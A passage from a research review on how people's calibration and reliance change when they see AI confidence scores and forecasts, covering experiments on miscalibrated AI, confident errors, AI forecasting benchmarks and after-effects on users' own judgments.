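Li and colleagues repeated their city experiment with 126 new people and told them at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned the right answer after each practice photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. About three quarters of those with an underconfident or overconfident AI now recognized that it was miscalibrated, but their choices didn't improve. Accuracy rose 7.0 points with the underconfident AI and 8.0 with the overconfident one, compared with 12.5 with the calibrated AI. The gains with the miscalibrated AIs were not significantly different from those in the earlier experiment.

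The warning reduced trust in the AI's answers as well as in its scores. Among people with the overconfident AI, the average trust rating for its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, though the AI was still right 70% of the time. Their adoption rate fell from 70% to 46%. The people who were warned accepted fewer wrong answers than those who weren't, but also rejected more right ones.

The wording may be partly responsible. The researchers illustrated overconfidence with an AI that displays 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Participants who applied a 20-point correction would have lowered 80% to 60%, which is below their own accuracy, and rejected the advice. This can't explain the result in the group with the underconfident AI. The example they saw also had a 20-point gap and should have made them more willing to accept the AI's advice, but their adoption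 rate rose only from 40% to 45%.

Participants in the age-judgment experiment by Kovach and colleagues also hardly changed how they updated their judgments when they knew the AI's accuracy. The practical lesson for designers is to correct the scores before displaying them, because users who know that a score is wrong still have to work out by how much.

### How do users react to confident mistakes?

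Some AI errors do more damage than others. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues showed people 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, then learned the truth and won or lost the bet.

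For some participants, the system behaved normally for ten questions, gave five wrong answers with confidence scores of 70% or more, and then behaved normally for the last 45. These participants bet 5 cents on average and got 78% of their judgments right, while people who saw no such errors bet 7 cents and got 89% right. Right answers with very low scores also reduced trust, but less.

A second experiment varied the number of confident errors. After five, participants' judgments largely recovered, and late in the experiment they were right 90% of the time, compared with 92% for people who saw none. Their bets stayed lower, at about 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. When the confident errors were all in math or all in trivia, distrust also spread to the other topic. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other.

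Dhuliawala and colleagues rightly see the lack of recovery as a reason to avoid confident errors, but some of the lasting caution was reasonable because users had no way to know that the fault had gone for good. In normal operation, the system was always right when its score was above 55%. By the end, a participant who kept a tally of scores of 70% or more would have seen about 14 right answers and 5 wrong ones, or 74% right, compared with 100% for people who saw no confident errors.

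The bets don't show whether participants were calibrated. Someone who cares only about the average payout should bet all 10 cents whether they think their judgment is 60% or 99% likely to be right, because each cent they bet has a positive expected gain. A smaller bet may reflect doubt or a dislike of losing money. The system's normal scores also weren't calibrated in the usual sense, because predictions shown with 60% confidence were always right.

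Recent experience also affects how people use perfectly calibrated scores. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) had doctors diagnose 30 written cases with a simulated AI. The researchers drew each confidence score at random between 50% and 95%, then made the AI's diagnosis correct with that probability. After each case, the doctors learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI.

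Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors who believed the scores would have had no reason to let trust affect their decisions, because each score already gave the chance that the diagnosis was right. Srinivasan and Thomason didn't assign trust at random, so other differences between doctors or cases may explain part of the pattern. Doctors chose diagnoses and gave only rough confidence ratings, so their calibration is unknown.

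### Learning an AI's accuracy from experience

Many systems show no score, so users have to learn from experience how often the AI is right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied this with 240 people in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Participants were given ten questions on each of three tasks (grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images), in varying order. A scripted AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on images. On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then learned the right answer. They also stated the probability that the AI would be right on the next question.

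The researchers compared these probabilities with a simple form of Bayes' rule that treats a belief as a record of imagined past answers. If a person starts at 70% and gives that belief the weight of ten answers, the rule treats them as having seen seven right and three wrong. One more right answer makes it 8 of 11, or 73%, and a wrong one makes it 7 of 11, or 64%. The researchers asked each person in advance what they would believe after a right answer and after a wrong one, to find out how much weight they gave their starting belief.

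Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as a Bayesian would (0.52 of the Bayesian step in the main analysis and 0.47 to 0.49 in the others). If the person who starts at 70% does the grammar task and sees the AI get three of ten questions right, they would end at 50% by updating like a Bayesian, but at 60%, twice the AI's real accuracy, by updating half as far. These estimates depend on answers to hypothetical questions, and any noise in those answers would make people seem to update less than they did.

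Expectations also carried over between tasks. If a participant's belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as the rational response, which seems too strict. An AI that writes well is probably better than average at planning too, and a user who knows nothing else should give that some weight. In the experiment, this habit led to errors because the AI's accuracy differed greatly between tasks. Participants also started out about 8 points more optimistic for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

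These beliefs predicted whether people relied on the AI. A belief 10 points higher was associated with about 21% higher odds of letting the AI answer, and self-confidence 10 points higher with about 14% lower odds. So a person with the wrong impression of an AI will tend to use it at the wrong times, even if they reason sensibly from that impression. Participants gave probabilities for how often the AI was right, not for particular answers, and the researchers judged those probabilities against Bayes' rule.

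### Do better choices mean better-calibrated beliefs?

People's choices and confidence often change separately. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy on a hard task rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, while their average confidence rating stayed about the same (3.66 before and 3.61 after). Explanations of the AI's answer then raised their confidence to 3.81 but didn't make them more accurate.

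In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms a second time with an AI's help. They changed their classification of the image in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. A study that recorded only the classifications would have missed about half of the changes. No group did the second reading without the AI, so a second look may explain some of them.

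People's confidence in their own answers may also change little with the AI's confidence. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, a 2024 experiment, clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnosis was 7.82 when the AI displayed high confidence and 7.69 when it displayed uncertainty. If the AI's scores are informative, this small gap suggests the clinicians made little use of them.

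*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measured the calibration of users' confidence in their own answers and found that moving toward the AI's confidence improved calibration for some people and worsened it for others. For example, an overconfident person who is less confident than the AI becomes more overconfident by moving toward the AI's confidence.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on calibrated beliefs. Its 301 participants read answers from language models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They saw explanations but no numerical scores. With the models' ordinary explanations, people tended to overestimate how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more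 accurate.

The researchers then had the models word their explanations to match their internal confidence, the probability a model computes for its answer. This narrowed the gap between people's stated probabilities and the models' accuracy, and people also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Conveying an AI's confidence can therefore improve users' calibration, at least when it is expressed in words to users who know little about the subject.

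The choice of questions may have exaggerated the original overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions spread roughly evenly across levels of model confidence. Their set therefore included many more uncertain questions than a normal mix would, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the set correctly. A participant who knew roughly how accurate a model usually is would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. A calibrated model stays calibrated when questions are selected by its confidence, but users who rely on a general impression of how good the model is will appear less calibrated.

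## What happens when people forecast real events with AI help?

AI systems now forecast real events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, but the main experiments on people who forecast with AI help have measured accuracy, not calibration. With real events, unlike faces and X-rays, the answer doesn't exist yet when the AI and the user forecast, so the AI can't have memorized it.

### How accurate are AI forecasters?

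ForecastBench is a public benchmark that scores AI systems on questions about the future and compares them with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It generates some questions from data series, such as share prices, and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

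However, the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute uses statistical extrapolation to estimate how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this, and the institute agrees that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that superforecasters still led on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 points to 75.8. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection to the extrapolation is sound.

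The forecasting platform Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions in the same weeks. Between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that AI bots also answered. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one team and the ten professionals into another. For a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), so 0 means the two teams did equally well.

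The bots averaged −1.25 against the professionals (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). A team would get that average by giving 69% to every outcome that happened when the professionals gave it 70%. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, which is like giving 57% instead of 70%. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in 2026, although they could read and discuss one another's forecasts and the bots could not.

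Both tournaments measure accuracy, so two systems with the same score could still differ in calibration. Users who adopted their forecasts would then differ in calibration in the same way.

### Are their probabilities calibrated?

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots in forecasting tournaments combine several forecasts, correct the result for past miscalibration, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum before submitting it. Bot makers disagree about how much such corrections help. Someone who asks a chatbot for a forecast usually gets a probability without these adjustments.

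Chatbots from late 2025 were overconfident when they had little information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market, and gave them the rules for resolving each question. It reports expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping forecasts by stated probability and averaging the gaps between each group's average forecast and the observed frequency, weighted by group size. The errors ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for GPT-5.2.

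The worst figure is probably inflated. Nel asked each model for its confidence that the answer was yes, and GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% on only one question. But only 40% of the questions resolved yes, and its separate yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered no while reporting a high number. It was probably reporting confidence in its own answer. If so, it was still poorly calibrated, because its average confidence of 80% was about 15 points too high and its answers with more than 90% confidence were wrong about 28% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, but only 14 of the 20 events it gave at least a 90% chance happened.

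Models from mid-2026 did better at the football World Cup, where three research groups tested them on the same 104 matches and got results that at first seem to conflict. Shianifar and Faiud (2026), in *AI World Cup 2026*, asked ten AI assistants to predict the whole tournament before it began and give a confidence value for each group-stage match. Across the ten assistants, average confidence was unrelated to accuracy (correlation of −0.060).

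This result is weak evidence that AI confidence is uninformative. The assistants all predicted between 42 and 46 of the 72 group-stage results correctly, and luck alone typically moves such a count by about four matches, so there was almost no real difference in accuracy for average confidence to predict. It is also unclear whether the confidence values referred to the result or the exact score. They averaged 67%, while the assistants got 60% of results and 10% of exact scores right, which would make the assistants overconfident by 7 points on results or 57 points on exact scores. Shianifar and Faiud themselves warn against treating the values as calibrated probabilities.

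*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) ranked each model's match forecasts by the model's stated confidence. The outcome that the model rated most likely happened 49.8% of the time in the least confident group and 73.1% of the time in the most confident group. So a user could learn something from a model's confidence in a particular match, even though comparing the average confidence of different models was useless.

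Schröder and colleagues also asked for separate probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. Averaged across seven models, these probabilities roughly matched observed frequencies, with deviations in some ranges but no consistent bias. Averaging can hide miscalibration in individual models, but these models mostly agreed with one another, so it could hide less here than in a more varied group.

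Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had each of four models search the web about a day before a match and give probabilities for a win, draw or loss. The expected calibration error for each model's most likely result ranged from 6.8 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 11.6 points (Claude Opus 4.8). All four were underconfident, meaning their favorites won more often than they predicted.

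Those errors are close to what luck would produce. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose top picks on 104 matches were spread over five of the groups would have an expected calibration error of about 8 points by chance. The tournament also had few upsets, so bookmakers' favorites did better than their odds implied too. The four models aren't four independent tests, since they picked the same result in 92% of matches. The World Cup results suggest that a current model with web access is roughly calibrated on football, with errors too small to measure in one tournament. Football matches are frequent and similar, and each has a betting market, so the finding may not carry over to rare political or economic events.

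Gemini had the lowest calibration error of the four models but was the least accurate, with a Brier score of 0.483 compared with 0.471 for the most accurate. These scores sum the squared errors over three possible results, so giving each result a one-third chance would score 0.667.

### Has the AI already seen the odds?

People who look up the odds on a match or an election and then ask an AI for a second opinion will often get a forecast that used the same odds. In the study by Ding and colleagues, each model's probability for the first-named team had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting market's. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast and ChatGPT in 92% of them. Gemini mentioned it in only 12% but gave similar probabilities, so some of the agreement may come from other shared information, such as team news and rankings.

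This makes double counting a risk for forecasters as well as doctors. Someone who sees 70% from the market and 70% from an AI that mostly repeats the market forecast should stay near 70%.

A second AI isn't much of a check on the first either. Schröder and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.943 between the probabilities from pairs of their seven models. Averaging all seven models' forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over a typical single model. A user who gets the same forecast from three chatbots should be only slightly more confident in it than if it came from one.

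A market price is also a forecast, and AI systems that are shown one often do worse than if they had copied it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's forecasters with the prices they had received. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August 2026, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it. The two that came closest were a Cassi AI system and the superforecasters' median. Most people in the age-judgment experiment by Caplin and colleagues also did worse than if they had copied the AI's percentages.

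Some departures from the market may still be worthwhile. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes *Prophet Arena*, a benchmark that gives models recent news and market prices and asks them for probabilities at several times before an event. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when the event was far off, but the market overtook them in the last hours because its prices reflected breaking news faster. An AI's forecast is therefore most likely to add information to the market price well before the outcome.

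### People with a GPT-4 assistant

Researchers were combining human and machine forecasts before chatbots existed. One team built a system called SAGE for the Hybrid Forecasting Competition run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. SAGE combined people's forecasts with those of statistical models that extrapolate from past data. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAGE was more accurate than a human-only baseline. This result doesn't show whether the people whose forecasts it used became better calibrated.

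Schoenegger and colleagues ran their own experiment in November 2023, when chatbots could hold a conversation about a forecast. The 991 participants in the final sample predicted six quantities for the end of December, including the number of refugees and migrants arriving in Europe across the Mediterranean, the number of commercial flights in operation, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three assistants, which they had to consult at least once:

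- GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, such as starting from base rates and weighing evidence on both sides.
- GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates.
- An older, weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to make forecasts.

The researchers measured the absolute error of each forecast, scaled so that they could average across questions with different units. The average error was 0.89 with the weak model, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the biased one. Compared with the weak model, the good assistant reduced error by 24% and the biased one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance.

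That is surprising, because the biased assistant was a much worse forecaster. When the researchers asked both for direct predictions, the good assistant was closer to the truth on all six questions. For instance, it overestimated the number of migrants by 20%, while the biased one did so by 471%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that talking through a forecast with a capable model helps people think, whether or not the model's own forecast is accurate. Another possibility is that both assistants gave people a rough sense of scale, since someone who has no idea how many flights operate in a day can gain from an estimate that is 50% too high.

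One question also had a large effect on the comparison. It asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of computing power that runs to an enormous number, and many participants seem to have given Bitcoin's price in dollars instead. The median forecast among people with the biased assistant was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, which made it much closer to the correct answer. Without this question, the average error was 0.67 with the weak model, 0.40 with the good assistant (a 41% reduction) and 0.47 with the biased one (29%), and the good assistant was significantly better than the biased one.

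Schoenegger and colleagues disclose that they decided to drop the question after seeing the data. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare forecasting advice, since the question mostly tested whether people knew what a hash rate was. But assistants also explain unfamiliar quantities to users. With or without the question, a deliberately biased assistant was much better than the weak model.

Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people forecast better with an AI than without one, because the comparison group also had a chatbot. That chatbot was less capable and was instructed not to forecast, so the benefit could come from the stronger model, from the numerical forecasts it gave, or from both. The researchers chose this design so that every group would spend time consulting an assistant. They think a chatbot is unlikely to make people forecast worse than they would without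 one, but they didn't test this.

The study also can't show whether anyone was calibrated. A participant who predicted 6,000 arrivals when the true number was 7,000 was off by 1,000, but never said how likely any outcome was. Testing calibration would have required probabilities, such as the chance of more than 5,000 arrivals, or ranges. If people are calibrated, about 90% of the ranges they give with 90% confidence should contain the answer. The good assistant was instructed to offer such ranges often, but the researchers didn't ask participants for them. Participants did give probabilities for three events before the main task, but the researchers used these only to sort participants by skill. The researchers also didn't record participants' predictions before they talked to the assistant, so the results don't show how far anyone moved toward its estimate.

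GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access in this experiment, and its training data ended in April 2023. Current systems can search for news and forecast far better, so people might now gain more by adopting their forecasts and lose more by adjusting them.

### Ming's pilot with Polymarket questions

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a more recent, small pilot study, did ask people for probabilities. Students and other adults recruited in Berkeley worked in teams of three. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 had one of four language models. Each team received ten questions from a pool of 30 on the prediction market Polymarket, about events that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each member entered their own probabilities.

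Ming watched how the people with AI worked and sorted them into three groups. Some mostly adopted the AI's answer, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and some reasoned back and forth with it. The table gives average Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 25.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
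| People who adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

If these results hold up, how people use an AI matters a lot. People who used it to check a guess did worse than if they had said 50% every time, while those who reasoned with it did better than any of the four models alone. Ming also found that, among people with AI, those who scored higher on a test of perspective-taking made more accurate forecasts (a correlation of −0.32 with error), while general cognitive ability made little difference.

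The study is too small and too loosely designed to support much of this. Nine people could come from as few as three teams, and teammates answered the same ten questions, so a lucky or unlucky set could shift a whole group's score. Ming also grouped people by how they had worked instead of assigning them to ways of working, so the results don't show that telling people to reason back and forth with the AI would improve their forecasts. Those who reasoned this way scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility than the others, and might have forecast well however they worked.

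Ming writes that the people who reasoned with the AI matched or beat the market, but they scored 3.8, slightly worse than the market's 3.5. The people who "adopted" the AI's answer can't have copied it faithfully, because they scored 10.4 and even the weakest model scored 7.1 alone. They may have moved only part of the way toward the AI's answer, as people usually do with advice, but this can't be checked because Ming recorded only one forecast per person and no initial beliefs.

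The scores look odd. Ming excluded one participant with a Brier score of −0.005, which is impossible for an average of squared errors. Judging by the reported confidence interval, the scores of people without AI also varied by only about 1 point from person to person. Scores on ten questions should vary much more. The score of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 80% or 20% would vary by 6 to 8 points between sets of ten questions. Ming acknowledges the low variation within groups but doesn't explain it. Ming presents the study as a pilot for a larger, preregistered one.

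The four models were also a weak selection for the time. Two were small open models with 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 and Qwen3), GPT-4o was from 2024, and only Gemini 3 Pro was new. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro tied for the best score, 4.6. With today's systems, people would have less room to improve on the AI's forecasts and would lose more accuracy by overriding them.

### What Ming's scores imply about calibration

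The paper doesn't report how well calibrated the AI or the participants were, although this could have been calculated from their probabilities. The Brier scores still set some limits. People who checked a guess scored 31.7. On this scale, the uncertainty term can't exceed 25 and resolution only lowers the score, so their reliability term must be at least 6.7. That corresponds to a typical gap of at least 26 percentage points between the probabilities they gave and how often the events happened. They were badly miscalibrated on these questions, though with so few people and questions some of the gap may be bad luck. The confidence interval for their score runs from 20.6 to 42.7, which includes the 25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

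The scores are much less informative about the other groups. Reliability can't be larger than the Brier score, so the people who reasoned with the AI had a typical calibration error of at most 19 points, but they could still have been substantially miscalibrated.

The market's score of 3.5 suggests that most of the questions were easy, since a calibrated forecaster would get about that score by always saying 96% or 4%. Someone who picked the right side every time but gave it only 62% would score 14.4, about the same as the people without AI. So those people may have known little about the events, or they may have known the likely answers but been too cautious. The first would be a problem of resolution and the second of calibration, and an AI that helped with one might not help with the other. Telling them apart requires the individual forecasts and outcomes.

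### An AI that withholds its answer

Ming also tested whether people would reason more if they had no answer to copy. Thirty other people, in ten teams, worked with a "Socratic" version of the weakest open model, which Ming had retrained to ask questions and refuse to give direct answers. Nine of them (30%) reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of 42 (21%) in the main study, a difference that could easily be chance.

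The people who did so scored 4.2, about as well as their counterparts with ordinary models. Those Ming classed as would-be adopters scored 14.9, no better than people without AI and worse than adopters who could see an answer (10.4). Withholding the forecast deprived these people of its help, and they didn't make up for it by thinking harder. Participants also disliked the Socratic model, rating their satisfaction about 1 to 2 on a 10-point scale.

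## Do users stay better calibrated once the AI is gone?

In experiments like Ming's, people can still consult the AI. But people also make judgments without one, for example when the tool doesn't cover a case or their new employer hasn't bought it. Having seen many AI probabilities could make them better or worse calibrated on their own. In the most direct experiment, only people who saw an AI that understated its own accuracy became better calibrated, and they did so by making all their judgments less extreme.

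### Three hundred novices and a 94%-accurate AI

In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026), Hegeman and colleagues asked 300 people for the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that indicates cancer when there are too many. Three specialists had agreed on the type of every cell, and participants knew that half were blasts. The novices began with calibration slopes near 0.28.

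After studying 40 labeled examples, participants judged 100 cells and learned the true type after each answer. For the next 100, they saw the AI's prediction after each answer instead of the true type. The researchers told them that the AI was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged 180 cells with no AI and no feedback. The analysis used 120 of these, because the other 60 were repeats. In this last phase, each participant's chance of winning $4 was one minus their Brier score.

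The researchers used a single AI but randomly assigned participants to see its predictions in one of three forms:

- **Cautious probabilities.** These were the AI's original output. Its developers had trained it to reproduce the averaged probability judgments of skilled human annotators, so it expressed human-like doubt although it was right 94% of the time. Its reliability, or calibration error, was 0.036.
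- **Calibrated probabilities.** The researchers stretched the original probabilities toward 0% and 100% on the log-odds scale, which cut the reliability to 0.005.
- **Verdicts.** Participants saw only "Blast" or "Non-Blast".

The table compares participants' own judgments in the first phase with those in the last.

| What participants saw | Reliability | Slope | Resolution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
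| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.29 → 0.55 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% |
| Calibrated probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% |
| Verdicts | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.29 → 0.33 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% |

Calibration improved only in the group that saw cautious probabilities. The average gap between that group's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 21 percentage points to 16, while the other groups stayed at 21 or 22. The group's probabilities were still too extreme, but much less so than before. At a slope of 0.55, a judgment given a 95% probability is right about 83% of the time, compared with 70% at the original slope.

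They didn't become reliably better than the others at telling the cells apart. Their resolution rose slightly, but the difference from the other groups' gains could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in every group.

The change in calibration still affected their overall scores. A rough Brier score, calculated as reliability minus resolution plus the 0.25 uncertainty term, fell from about 0.255 to 0.223 for the group that saw cautious probabilities. The other two groups finished at about 0.26 after 200 practice cells, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

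### Why the calibrated probabilities didn't help

A highly accurate AI has to be very confident to be calibrated, because its average confidence must equal its accuracy. An AI that is right 94% of the time can't have confidence of 75% or less in more than 24% of its answers, even if it is completely certain of the rest. In the experiment, the calibrated version gave a probability of at most 10% or at least 90% for more than 80% of the cells. A calibrated AI that was always right would give only 0% or 100%, which amounts to revealing the right answer.

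Seeing only the right answers is a poor way to learn calibration. Someone who says 95% and turns out to be wrong may have been overconfident, or this may have been the one case in 20 that they allowed for. To find out, they would have to group their answers by stated probability and count how many in each group were right. The participants had already seen 100 right answers in the first phase, and the two groups that then saw verdicts or near-certain probabilities were no better calibrated at the end.

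An AI's probability is easier to learn from because it is on the same scale as the participant's own answer. But a calibrated 98% reflects what the AI knows. A novice who is right about 70% of the time should be about 70% confident on average, and the cautious probabilities were a better example of that. Hegeman and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how well the AI's display matches the learner. The calibrated probabilities seem to have done no harm, perhaps because the participants' own answers were already so extreme. In the first phase, nearly half of all answers were at most 10% or at least 90%.

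### Did people learn which cells are hard?

A person whose forecasts are too extreme can correct them in two ways. Suppose they give each of 100 cells a 95% chance of being a blast, and 70 of them are blasts. They could lower all 100 answers to 70%. Or they could learn that 50 of the cells are easy, with 45 blasts among them, and that the other 50 are hard, with 25 blasts, and then say 90% for the easy ones and 50% for the hard ones. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21. Only the second correction shows that the person has learned something about cells, because the first requires only knowing that they were overconfident.

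To test which of these had happened, Hegeman and colleagues fitted a linear-in-log-odds curve to each person's judgments in each phase, then replaced each stated probability with the corresponding frequency on the curve. This correction cancels any uniform change in confidence. In the example, it turns both the original 95% answers and the toned-down 70% answers into 70%. But it leaves the 90% and 50% answers unchanged, so a person who had learned which cells are hard would have more spread-out corrected judgments in the last phase than in the first.

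They then compared the whole distributions, using Blackwell's idea of when one source of information is better than another for every decision. For calibrated judgments with the same average, one source is better in this sense when its distribution is a spread-out version of the other's.

The corrected judgments were only slightly more spread out in the last phase, by about the same amount in all three groups, including the one that had seen only verdicts. The AI's probabilities were far more spread out. Participants who saw the cautious probabilities therefore picked up much of the AI's general level of doubt without learning which cells warranted it.

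The researchers made this comparison by inspecting graphs, without a statistical test, and hadn't planned it before the experiment. However, the resolution and accuracy results point to the same conclusion, as does the design. The cautious and calibrated versions ranked the cells identically, so they gave the same information about which cells were hard and differed only in how confident they were.

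### Confidence that drifts toward the AI's

An AI can also leave people worse calibrated. *As Confidence Aligns*, which found that moving toward an AI's confidence helps some people and harms others, also tested people after the AI was taken away. Its 270 participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and education, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, stating their confidence each time. In the middle block, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

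The AI was right on 80% of its questions and had an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was roughly calibrated overall. Participants were right only 64% of the time on their own, and their accuracy didn't change across the three blocks. But their confidence moved closer to the AI's average in the middle block, even though they stated it before seeing the AI's answer to each question. In the last block, it was still closer than at the start.

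For most participants, moving toward the AI's confidence was a move in the wrong direction. In the middle block, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward it would make them more overconfident. Only 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and they stood to gain from moving toward it. The other 44 were underconfident, and moving toward the AI helped them up to a point. Before people worked with the AI, the more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link had disappeared by the last block (0.03).

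People who learned after each question whether they were right drifted less, and by the last block their confidence was no longer reliably closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched.

The experiment had no group that answered all 120 questions alone, so part of the rise in confidence may have come from practice. The researchers point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice wouldn't explain. But that drop could be due to chance, since people who score unusually high once tend to score lower the next time. Participants also earned bonuses for accuracy but not for stating their confidence honestly.

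The same shift in confidence was probably appropriate while the AI was present. Among the 90 people who had the AI as an advisor and could revise their answers, final answers matched the AI's 88% of the time. People who mostly adopt the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% confident in them. Their average confidence in their final answers was typically within 3 points of the AI's, compared with 8 points for their first answers. The paper doesn't report calibration error for the final answers, but average confidence looks about right. The harm comes later, when people work alone at 64% accuracy and keep some of the confidence they borrowed from the AI.

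*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people who relied more on the AI's advice became more confident in both themselves and the AI, regardless of how confident they were beforehand. The study measured confidence before and after a task, but not calibration.

The income and blood-cell results are both consistent with people absorbing an AI's general level of confidence. In the income experiment, the AI was much more confident than most participants' accuracy justified, so they became more overconfident. In the blood-cell experiment, the AI's cautious probabilities were less extreme than the novices' own answers, so the novices became less extreme. In both cases, the effect on calibration depended on how the AI's confidence compared with the user's own confidence and accuracy, so the AI's own calibration didn't determine it.

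### What calibration training achieves without an AI

People become better calibrated when they see their own record. In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people assessed 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and received comprehensive feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

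Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested feedback on calibration separately from teaching about the subject. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, some students saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it for a few minutes with an experimenter, who advised them to avoid extreme answers where appropriate. Others heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third group received no training. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage of right answers.

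| Training | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Resolution, hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on own calibration | 19 → 11 points | 4 → −2 points | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Art history lecture | 18 → 18 points | 4 → 11 points | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| None | 19 → 17 points | 5 → 2 points | 0.055 → 0.056 |

Feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't help students tell the periods apart. Similarly, the confidence of the blood-cell group that saw cautious probabilities changed without a clear gain in knowledge. Feedback also cut the calibration error on hard slides from 0.095 to 0.067, although that drop wasn't significantly larger than the change in the untrained group. The lecture helped students tell the periods apart, but it left them just as overconfident on the hard slides and more overconfident on the easy ones.

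Shorter and cheaper versions of calibration training have had mixed results. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) gave people individual feedback by computer. The feedback lowered their confidence in forecasts of baseball games and of a card game, but improved overall calibration only in the card game. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging version of their training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration.

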